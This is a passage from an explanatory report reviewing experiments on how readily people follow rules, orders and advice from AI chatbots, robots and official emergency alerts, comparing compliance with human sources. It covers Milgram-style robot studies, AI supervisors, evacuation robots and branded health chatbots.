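The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed 0.4 points, from about 4.7 points lower for ChatGPT to 5.4 points higher. The result passes the test, so a large effect of being an AI, in either direction, is very unlikely in this task. A difference of four or five points is still possible. That might be negligible in a coin game, but it would affect many people if it carried over to a chatbot with millions of users.

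### Why people followed the rule

To explain why nearly two-thirds of people paid to follow a pointless rule, Suri and colleagues use a framework called CRISP, which treats compliance (*C*) as a function of four things:

*C* = *f*(*R*, *I*, *S*, *P*)

*R* is respect for rules as such, *I* is incentives, *S* is what people think others do and expect, and *P* is concern for anyone the behaviour affects. In the coins task, breaking the rule earns money and hurts nobody, so *I* works against compliance and *P* gives no reason to comply. The remaining reasons to comply are *R* and *S*.

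The researchers measured the expectations after the task. They asked participants what share of others had followed the rule, and paid more for accurate guesses. They also asked how socially appropriate it was to follow or break the rule, first in the participant's own view and then in the view of other Prolific users. Lastly, participants said what they would do if 0–20% of others disapproved of breaking the rule, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 100%, and then answered the same questions about the share of others who followed it.

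Almost none of these answers depended on who had set the rule. Participants guessed that 68% of people had followed ChatGPT's rule and 67% the human's, both slightly too high. In each group, 44% said they would comply if hardly anyone else disapproved of violations. If nearly everyone disapproved, 74% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% the human's. That last difference is statistically significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.04), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Roughly a third of participants said they would follow the rule whatever others thought of violations, and about one in six said they never would.

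People who expected others to comply were more likely to have complied themselves. They stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. The answers about hypothetical levels of disapproval avoid part of that problem, but they also came from people who had already made one choice.

Participants complied with ChatGPT as much as with another Prolific user, even though they felt less close to it. Suri and colleagues had expected this weaker closeness to reduce compliance. To measure closeness, they had participants move two circles, one for themselves and one for the rule-setter, together or apart on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 5.7 for the Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT.

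In the hypothetical questions, when 61–80% of others disapproved of violations, 82% of participants who felt relatively close to ChatGPT said they would follow its rule, compared with 62% of those who felt distant. For the human, the figures were 83% and 70%. In the coins task itself, the gap was only five points for ChatGPT and under four for the human, and neither was significant. Participants who felt close to the rule-setter also believed more strongly that people should follow rules in general. It's therefore uncertain whether feeling close to ChatGPT makes people more compliant, or whether agreeable people report both more closeness and more compliance. Testing this would require an experiment that changes how close people feel.

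Participants also reported similar trust in the two kinds of rule-setter. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in AI at 2.87 and in other Prolific users at 2.83, both just below neutral. Their general attitudes to AI didn't predict whether they followed ChatGPT's rule.

### A baseline without an institution

The coins experiment gives a baseline for later studies of branding but doesn't estimate a branding effect, because neither ChatGPT nor an anonymous Prolific user is an institution with a right to make rules. The baseline is high. If 64% of users followed an arbitrary instruction from a city's chatbot, that alone would not be evidence that the city's name had any influence, because people followed instructions from ChatGPT and the Prolific user just as often.

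The result also looks like compliance rather than obedience, because who set the rule made little difference to compliance in an earlier study with the same task. In that study, Suri, Gächter, Kube and another colleague attributed the rule to the experimenters, to an anonymous stranger, or to someone who shared or opposed the participant's party politics. The experimenters are the closest thing to an institution in these studies, so this is weak evidence that official status doesn't strongly affect whether people follow trivial rules.

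A branded version would be easy to run. One group could read that the city's AI assistant had chosen the rule, and another that an unnamed assistant had. The study would have to be larger than the original, with about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 64% to 69%. The rule should concern something a city has a right to regulate.

### Robots in the experimenter's place

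*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would hurt someone on a machine's orders. A humanoid robot gave the orders to 20 people, and a professor gave them to another 20. Both groups followed the shortened Milgram procedure, which stops at 150 volts.

In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth. Konrad Maj, who supervised the sessions, said that as far as the team knew, they were the first to show that people would harm another person because a robot told them to.

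With only 20 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 21 percentage points in each direction, so the robot could have had noticeably less authority than the professor without the difference showing up in the results. Obedience in the shortened procedure is also usually so high that differences are hard to see. The result is solid evidence that people will follow a robot's harmful orders in a laboratory, but weak evidence of how a robot's authority compares with a person's.

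Robot and human experimenters differ more clearly when the task is boring. Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that kept growing, and pressed them to continue when they wanted to stop. UM Today, the university's news site, reported that 46% of participants kept working for 80 minutes under a small, child-like robot, even after saying they wanted to quit. Some tried to avoid the task or argued with the robot before giving in. When a person ran the session, 86% stayed for the full time. Participants also protested more to the robot than to the person.

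The SWPS University psychologists later borrowed the file task to study robots as managers. Participants worked under either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot, which encouraged them verbally whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% the human. On average, people changed 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot. This gap is much larger than the gap in the number of files, so a few very slow workers may have raised the average under the robot.

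A 12-point gap in obedience is hard to establish in a laboratory, because researchers need about 230 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, it points in the same direction as the Canadian result. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) also points in that direction. It describes a study in which people searched blurry radar images for targets while a coach urged them to keep going. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than ten with a robot. Military cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with the human and roughly 8 to 11 with robots. Cadets are used to taking orders, but that seems to have made them persist longer only with the human coach.

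### AI supervisors at work

At work, refusing an instruction can have consequences, and the person giving it usually has a recognised right to do so. Software already sets goals and monitors performance in some companies. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. In the first and fourth, which compared human and AI supervisors, people followed the AI's unethical instructions less often than the human's. The fourth experiment attached incentives to the choice, which matters because people are poor at predicting their own obedience, as shown by the nurses who said on paper that they would refuse an overdose.

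Lanz, Briker and Gerpott explain their results by perceived mind, meaning how far people believe an entity can think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, people saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor, which partly explained why they complied less. Two further experiments varied perceived mind directly, one between two AI supervisors and the other between two human ones. This helps isolate the effect of perceived mind, because two AIs differ in fewer ways than a human and an AI do. The effect depended on the employee's age and general tendency to comply without dissent.

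Perceived mind fits Milgram's idea of the agentic state fairly well, although he developed that idea for human authorities. If people obey by handing responsibility to someone else, an algorithm without a mind is a poor candidate to receive it. But a company's AI has a human employer behind it who could take the blame. If employees saw the employer as the real source of the order, the difference between the two supervisors should shrink.

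Employees resist an AI boss's good orders as well as its bad ones, so their resistance to bad orders doesn't show that an AI boss makes workplaces more ethical. In *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025) asked 1,642 people in six experiments to imagine a supervisor recommending charitable acts, such as volunteering or giving money to a colleague in trouble. Participants moved less towards the recommendation when it came from an AI.

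The first experiment, described in the preprint *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (2024), shows how the team measured this. Participants said how many of 832 weekend hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work. They then read an email from either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" recommending 416 hours, and chose again. The measure of compliance was

(final choice − first choice) / (recommendation − first choice)

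so 0 means that a person didn't move and 1 means that they moved all the way to the recommendation. The average was 0.67 for the manager and 0.34 for the algorithm. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047) and slipped to *p* = 0.067 once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The measure is also unstable for people whose first choice was already close to 416, because the denominator is then tiny. The second experiment, about walking for charity, found a smaller but steadier difference, 0.64 to 0.45. The evidence lies more in the repetition across six experiments than in any one of them.

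Xu and colleagues explain the difference by evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you, which people felt less with an AI supervisor. Both supervisors in the first experiment had the same formal power. Participants read that either one assessed their performance every day and that all their behaviour counted. Apparently, an algorithm that can mark people down still doesn't make them feel judged in the way a manager does.

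An institution's name may make people comply because they fear penalties. Staff who see their employer's logo on a chatbot know that they could be penalized, but they may not feel the discomfort of looking bad in front of someone. They might feel it if they knew that a manager read the conversations.

### Advice and orders to cheat

In the supervisor experiments, people had no strong wish to do what the supervisor asked. The result changes when a machine recommends something people may already be tempted to do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. Higher numbers earned more money. Before rolling, most participants read a short piece of advice encouraging either honesty or lying. People had written half of the texts, and the researchers had produced the other half with GPT-J, an early open language model,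 which they trained on the human examples. They screened both sets for coherence and used 20 texts of each type.

Advice to lie made people more dishonest, by about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. Advice to be honest had no effect from either source. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference. This is discouraging for disclosure as a remedy, but it applies only to disclosing that an adviser is an AI, since participants weren't told whether an institution stood behind the advice.

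The lopsided result suggests that the advice gave people permission to lie. A person who wants the extra money can use the AI's recommendation as an excuse, but she needs no excuse to be honest. This is a kind of compliance, though the adviser's authority may have little to do with it.

*When Humans Obey AI* examines which people are most likely to follow instructions, rather than advice, from AI. Over six studies with 972 participants, the researchers developed the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-item questionnaire whose two parts measure whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and how readily they defer to it. Responses to the items were highly consistent with one another (the usual reliability statistic was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1), and the researchers also checked whether scores were stable over a week.

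In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted as the experimenter and told people to cheat at dice. People who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more, so it predicts behavior, which most surveys of trust in chatbots haven't been shown to do. But this correlation can't show how many people would have cheated without the instruction, or how many would have obeyed a human experimenter.

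High scorers also may not have been submissive. They tended to be less agreeable, to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, to see AI as more human-like, and to think less critically about its output. The researchers propose two routes to obedience, one through conformity and submission and the other through dominance and exploitation. A person on the second route may follow a chatbot's order to cheat because it suits him. An order that costs him money, like the rule about the coins, would distinguish the two motives.

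### When a robot claims to be in charge

In a 2021 study by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, a robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, the opposite of what we would expect if apparent authority increased compliance. Participants did tasks that involved attention and memory. After they gave an answer, the robot tried to talk them into changing it. The robot was a peer to some participants and, to others, an authority that controlled financial rewards and penalties.

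One possible reason is that people resented a robot with power over them, much as Milgram's participants balked when told they had no choice. The kind of authority may matter too. The senior robot's control over pay gave people no reason to trust its memory more. A role that implied relevant expertise, such as a doctor for a health question or a tax official for a tax question, might have had a different effect.

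*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the results on robot authority mixed. The paper cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that they thought had greater authority than the experimenter. In another, participants worked with both a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. Of these robot experiments, this one comes closest to showing that influence depends on the role rather than on whether a human or a robot fills it. But the paper also cites work suggesting that people may not accept a robot's right to punish them.

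The Manitoba researchers got a similar result when they tried different machines. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young compared a humanoid robot with a disc-shaped one and a machine that resembled a computer server. About half the participants kept renaming files, and neither the machine's body nor its apparent autonomy made a detectable difference. The researchers suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people attribute to the machine. With 32 participants, though, the experiment could have missed all but very large effects, and attributed authority may accompany obedience without causing it.

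### Why the results differ

Four of the experiments that compared a machine with a person gave these rates:

| Request | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the person |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a signal while coins disappear | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Give electric shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Rename files, supervised by Pepper or a human | 63% | 75% |
| Rename files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |

The harm in an order could explain only some of these differences. People may accept a machine's trivial rules but reject its immoral orders, which would explain the results of the coins task and the studies of unethical supervisors. But people obeyed a robot as much as a professor in the shock experiment, and they obeyed a robot less than a person in the file-renaming studies, where the request was harmless. The shock experiment was too small to overturn the findings on unethical supervisors, but the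 file studies need another explanation.

The length of the task may partly explain the difference. The coin game took 20 seconds and required one decision, while the file-renaming task lasted as long as the participant could be persuaded to continue. Participants could quit at any point, and a human supervisor who would notice and disapprove could deter them each time they considered it. Evaluation apprehension would then matter most in long, dull tasks. If so, an official chatbot should be nearly as effective as a human official at getting someone to take a single action, such as filling in a form, but much less effective at keeping someone on a tedious course of treatment. No experiment has compared these two cases directly.

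A robot's physical presence can also increase compliance. In a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more willing to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. But a character on a screen can be as effective as a person. Tanja Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character or a human on a video call lead people through up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all of them in both conditions. ChatGPT, which had no body or face, also matched a person in the coins task.

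Studies disagree on whether people comply more with human-like AI. People followed a robot security guard more often if they saw it as human-like, and Xu, Zhao and Yu found that people complied more with a more human-like AI supervisor. Yet Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that users like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. A friendly voice may increase compliance when it depends on people feeling judged or close to the AI, and reduce it when they want an impersonal source of correct instructions. A chatbot's popularity with users is therefore a poor guide to how often they will do what it tells them.

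In experiments comparing AI with humans, the difference in compliance doesn't seem to depend on whether the AI and the human give commands or advice. The distinction matters less here than Milgram's variations might suggest, since direct instruction mattered most in those. People complied with AI as much as with humans when given a rule about coins or advice to cheat. They complied less with an AI supervisor than with a human one, both when the supervisor gave unethical instructions and when it made charitable recommendations. Commands may still get more compliance than advice from either source.

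Finally, human researchers oversaw the machine in all these experiments. They recruited the participants, wrote the robot's lines and could step in if something went wrong. A participant who pressed the tenth button for a robot at SWPS University could reasonably assume the university had approved the procedure. In the coins task, people who got ChatGPT's rule mostly disagreed that it felt as if it came from a real person, but their average answer was 2.45 on a five-point scale, so the feeling wasn't absent. They also read the rule in instructions that the researchers had written.

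This makes it hard to say how much of the authority is the machine's own. The robot's authority may have come from the professor, as the fellow participant's did when Milgram's experimenter left the room and put him in charge. If so, the robot experiments already include a form of institutional backing, and their compliance rates may be too high to serve as a baseline for an AI system without that backing. Researchers could separate the two sources of authority by telling some participants that a named person had approved the machine's orders and would answer for the result, and others that nobody had reviewed the orders.

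## Official instructions in emergencies

Someone who refuses to rename files for a robot loses nothing, but someone who ignores a correct order to leave a burning building may die, and she may have only a minute or two to check it. Because the benefit of following a correct order is so large, the break-even model implies that obeying an official system can make sense even if it is often wrong. This depends heavily on the type of error, since a false alarm usually wastes some time and frightens people badly, while a wrong direction during a real fire can kill them.

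### A robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room without knowing what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In some sessions it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the conference room.

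While the participants sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected the failures to discourage people from following it. Because that group was so small, the true rate of following after a failure could be as low as 75%, so the failures may still have had some effect.

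The team also ran smaller exploratory studies, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people did not take the safe way out, and some of them headed for the dark room. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The words on its side may have helped, but the experiment can't show this because it didn't include an unmarked robot for comparison. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered: participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In that last case the authority belonged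 to the university, as it may also have in the shock experiment where a robot gave orders.

Later work supports part of the 2016 result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed its guidance, in a study with 112 people. We can therefore be fairly confident that people will follow a robot in a staged alarm. The more surprising finding, that people follow a robot they have just seen fail, still rests mostly on the 2016 study.

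That finding did not hold in a computer simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and people who distrusted it tended not to use it. Participants chose before each round, with no smoke and no physical robot in front of them. Any of these differences could explain why they were more careful.

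### What the word "emergency" adds

The closest thing to a test of an emergency label, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), also took place on a screen. Online participants entered a simulated office, where a robot led them to a meeting room by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other, towards an equally close exit. Each participant saw one of four messages, with about 60 people per message. A group from an earlier study had seen no message.

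| What the robot told people | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing (earlier study) | 11.9% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22.0% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

The fairest test of the label is to compare the "robot" and "emergency robot" messages, which are otherwise identical. The emergency message did better by 6.7 percentage points (19 people against 15), but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from about 9 points lower with the emergency label to 23 points higher. The emergency message did significantly better than no message at all, but so might any message that addresses people directly and gives them a reason.

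More people followed a robot presented as knowing the closest exit than one presented as an "emergency robot", although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, claiming relevant knowledge was more persuasive than claiming a role. This fits Hofling's hospital study, where trust in the doctor's expertise also played a part.

### Who sends the warning

Governments issue emergency instructions to far more people than any robot does, and researchers have studied for decades what makes people follow them. According to *What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of messages after the Boston Marathon bombing, scholars in the field have concluded that the content and style of official messages matter most. The sender's name is part of that content. *Decoding cooperation-oriented protective behavior amid public health crisis* gives the name a larger role and describes people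 as considering who is speaking before what is said, particularly when they are uncertain and have too much information.

These views are compatible if the sender's name makes people believe a message and the content tells them what to do. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a warning separately by removing the source, hazard, location, time or guidance from wildfire and chemical-release alerts. The effects of an omission differed between the two hazards, which is evidence against using a single figure for the effect of a sender's name. The study measured how people understood, believed and made decisions about sample messages, but did not observe whether they evacuated.

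*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted the government's warnings more than the AI's. When both sources agreed, trust and the intention to take protective action rose further. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. Anticipated regret is a reason to comply that has little to do with who is entitled to give orders. Emergency agencies would also need to know how people respond when an AI writes the warning and the government signs it.

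Urgency also changes behaviour. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment, conducted during real weather events, in which people took more action when the warning came closer to the event. Describing the likely damage as well as the weather had no such effect.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a text message about an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to "Seek immediate shelter" and added, "This is not a drill." The wording quoted in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic* does not include a sender's name. The alert looked official because of its commanding tone and the way it was delivered, reaching mobile phones and interrupting local television.

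Hawaii's missile alert went out at 8:07 a.m., and by 8:19 Tulsi Gabbard, who represented the state in Congress, had tweeted that it was false, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert*. The official correction took 38 minutes. The University of Delaware estimated that people would have had perhaps 20 minutes to act if the missile had been real.

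University of Georgia researchers surveyed residents about what they did after the false missile alert. Most did not panic. Harlow's *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert* reports that a majority looked for information on social media or asked family and friends whether the alert was real, which the researchers call "social milling". About 16% saw Gabbard's tweet and passed it on, according to BBC Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the survey probably overstates how many people checked online.

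Most of the people surveyed asked questions even when an official command gave them only minutes to act. They could also have obeyed, since a person can text a relative while sheltering. The survey is therefore evidence against unquestioning obedience, but weaker evidence of how many people sheltered.

Checking also helps only if the answers people get are accurate. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain Danger in network experiments* (2020) reports that people who could talk to each other made fewer needless evacuations than isolated people, but also fewer necessary ones, because false reassurance spread among them. In Hawaii the reassurance happened to be true. If it had been false, people who waited the 12 minutes until Gabbard's tweet would have lost more than half the time available.

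### The evacuation alert in Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, two days after deadly wildfires broke out, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation alert to nearly 10 million residents. The county had intended it only for people near the Kenneth Fire, in and around the West Hills neighbourhood (*Emergency Alert Sent in Error*, 2025). A congressional report later attributed the error to a technical fault (Newsday, 2025).

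Unlike the Hawaii text, the false Los Angeles wildfire warning opened with the name of an institution, the Los Angeles County Fire Department. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reproduces the message, which told people to be ready to evacuate, gather family, pets and supplies, and follow the news. It did not tell anyone to leave, so a Long Beach resident who packed a bag and stayed at home had followed its instructions.

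Thomas, Sandlin and Steigerwald (2025), in *Wildfire Survey*, questioned a representative panel of 1,360 county residents. During the fires, 10% left home for any reason. This includes people who fled actual fires, so the share who left because of the false alert must be lower than roughly 10%. In the same period, 17% prepared an emergency kit, 36% checked government websites and 42% followed the news for updates. The survey doesn't separate responses to the false alert from responses to everything else that week. Since 27% had already put together an emergency kit before January, the low figure for kits isn't a sign of disobedience.

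Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025), in *From fire to fault*, asked people about the phone alerts themselves. The false alert had little effect on trust in the alert system. People who had to evacuate and received a late alert or none were the unhappiest with the system. Respondents most trusted Watch Duty, an app with an up-to-date map of the fires. In this case, people seem to have trusted useful information more than an official name.

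### AI on emergency lines

Emergency call centres in the United States have begun using AI to answer calls, mostly on non-emergency lines. Short-staffed centres are using it to relieve dispatchers of routine calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Police in Boulder, Colorado, chose an AI agent named Ashley for their non-emergency line, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). A Massachusetts dispatch centre is introducing a system that also offers multilingual support, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

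Calls to the emergency number still mostly go to people. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reported that Salt Lake's dispatch centre planned to launch an AI assistant on 4 December 2026 for routine calls only and to keep trained dispatchers on 911. New Orleans has gone slightly further by using AI to screen some duplicate 911 calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

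These systems route calls and take reports, a much more limited role than ordering evacuations, but callers still have to decide whether to accept what they hear. If a system wrongly treated a new crash as a duplicate, a caller who believed the message and hung up could leave someone without an ambulance, while one who doubted it would stay on the line and might reach a person.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often callers follow these systems' instructions. The number of calls handled measures use, not compliance. It is also unclear how consistently the systems disclose that they are AI. A name like Ashley doesn't indicate it, and callers may not guess. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of public health messages, found that audiences did not suspect AI use in professional-quality text, and that their trust in the source fell substantially if they learned of it only afterwards.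 An emergency service that doesn't disclose its AI may therefore lose trust it will need later if callers find out.

### The cost of doubt

An emergency manager might object that teaching people to question official systems will lead to more deaths. People already respond too slowly. They often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, and they pass nearby emergency exits to reach a familiar door, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute points out. The World Meteorological Organization partly credits early warning systems for a threefold fall in deaths from weather disasters, according to Nautilus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) warns that people who know about convincing fakes may hesitate when a real alert arrives.

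This is a serious objection, but the evidence from Los Angeles points to a different weakness, which is late warnings. In the part of Altadena where most of the deaths occurred, evacuation orders came long after the first reports of burning houses, according to Fortune (2025). More deference to the fire department would not have helped people it had not yet warned. The survey by Husker and colleagues likewise suggests that late and missing alerts damage an alert system's standing more than one false alarm does.

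Frequent false alarms may tire people of warnings and lower the government's credibility, according to research cited in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, who studied a false alert sent to millions of phones around Toronto in 2020, argue that agencies should treat such alerts as hazards in their own right. On this view, an AI system that issued more false warnings would weaken the agency's authority.

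Giving people a reason does not have to slow them down. In the 2020 simulation, the short message about the closest exit drew the most followers, and they got out about as fast as people who had seen no message. A longer explanation added about seven seconds and persuaded no more people. A long disclaimer during a fire could plausibly cause a similar delay, although Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues did not test one.

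The case for deference is also much stronger for some instructions than for others. People who leave when an alarm sounds lose little, even if there is no fire. But people who follow a robot's directions towards a dark room have to ignore an exit sign they can see, and if the robot is wrong, those who trust it most are in the greatest danger.

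## Studies that put an institution's name or a professional title on AI advice

In an emergency, the effect of an official name is hard to isolate because an alarm, a crowd and time pressure can also affect what people do. Researchers can get closer to it by giving people ordinary advice on a screen and varying who appears to offer it. However, the studies that varied the name mostly asked people what they thought or would do, while those that recorded actual behavior used the same name for everyone.

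### What people did

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, watched people act on bad advice from a chatbot. They told 15 participants that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot and asked them to use it to set up a work-from-home laptop. The laptop was really a Windows machine running inside a web page, which let the researchers log every change. The five tasks, given in varying order, covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

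Twelve of the 15 participants (80%) carried out at least some of the bad advice, and eight of them carried out all of it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 96%. Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they already knew. They mostly accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's reason (one program might catch what another missed) matched their own beliefs.

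The paper's title, apparently a participant's words, describes obedience in the strict sense, but it's less clear whose authority participants were obeying. The researchers told participants in writing to complete each task "based on the advice of the AI chatbot", which was in effect an order to comply. Participants also couldn't check the advice online, and a mistake would not have harmed their own computers. Everyone got the same description of the chatbot, so the study can't show whether calling it a cybersecurity specialist made any difference.

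A chatbot's writing style can also suggest a professional title. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific version used formal language, statistics and references to medical experts, and the friendly version used humour and emojis. When the team asked a separate group which role suited the chatbot, "Health Expert" accounted for 28 of 42 choices for the scientific version and 11 of 44 for the friendly one.

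In the main experiment, 57 people went through one of the two conversations and then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a deliberate error, and every reply linked to two pages with the correct information. The scientific manner did not significantly change how often people agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. But with fewer than 30 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

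The style may have affected how often people checked the sources. Two-thirds of the participants clicked no links, but people opened the source pages more often with the friendly version (*p* = 0.007), perhaps because the scientific style made checking seem less necessary. This result is fragile. The researchers used Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes the variance is about equal to the mean after accounting for the other variables. In the raw data, the variance was about 58 and the mean 3.6, because four people opened the pages more than 20 times each. A few heavy users like these can make *p*-values from this method much too small. There was also no such overall effect on the number of different links people clicked, and people with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific version.

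The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, ran a far larger trial with the innovation charity Nesta and described it in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023). About 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's constipation. A control group of 1,090 saw only the page. The others also had a chatbot, which was a plain box in the corner, a cartoon character called Arthur, a large box across the top of the page, or the same large box with an opening message about the limits of AI.

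Only 40% of the people who had a chatbot messaged it. About half of those with a large version did, compared with fewer than a third of those with one in the corner. The groups with a chatbot scored slightly lower on the questions than the control group, although BIT read the conversations and found no wrong information from the chatbot. People who messaged the chatbot did better than those who ignored it, but they may just have been more diligent. BIT guesses that the chatbot distracted people from a short page that already answered the questions.

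Most people didn't consult the chatbot, let alone obey it, even though it was on a government page. The control group also saw a government page, so the trial measures only the effect of adding a chatbot to an official page. To measure the effect of the official name, BIT would have needed another group with the same chatbot on an unbranded page.

### What people said they would do

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) is the closest test of an official name's effect, and its result is the opposite of what a simple theory of authority would predict. The participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, known as ASHAs, who connect households with the public health system. They looked at mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that gave the same basic health information in different voices.

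The neutral chatbot had a picture of a robot and stated the facts plainly. A second reported what most ASHAs in the area did, and a third told stories about an individual colleague. The official one displayed the health department's emblem and opened its answers with phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". In a pilot, all five workers who saw it said the government was speaking.

Each worker read four answers, some right and some wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Two concerned routine matters, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two concerned harder cases, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. These are the shares of answers the workers said they would follow:

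| Chatbot's voice | Right, routine | Wrong, routine | Right, hard | Wrong, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

The workers accepted correct answers from the health department's chatbot about as often as those from other sources, but they rejected nearly all of its wrong answers. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which indicates how appropriate their reliance was, was more than 80 percentage points for the official chatbot and roughly 30 for the neutral one.

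The percentages are based on small numbers of answers. Calculating back from them suggests that workers accepted 2 of 25 wrong answers from the health department and 18 of 33 from the neutral chatbot. Even so, if the answers are treated as independent, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Workers accepted the largest share of wrong answers, about 34 of 36, from the chatbot that told a colleague's story.

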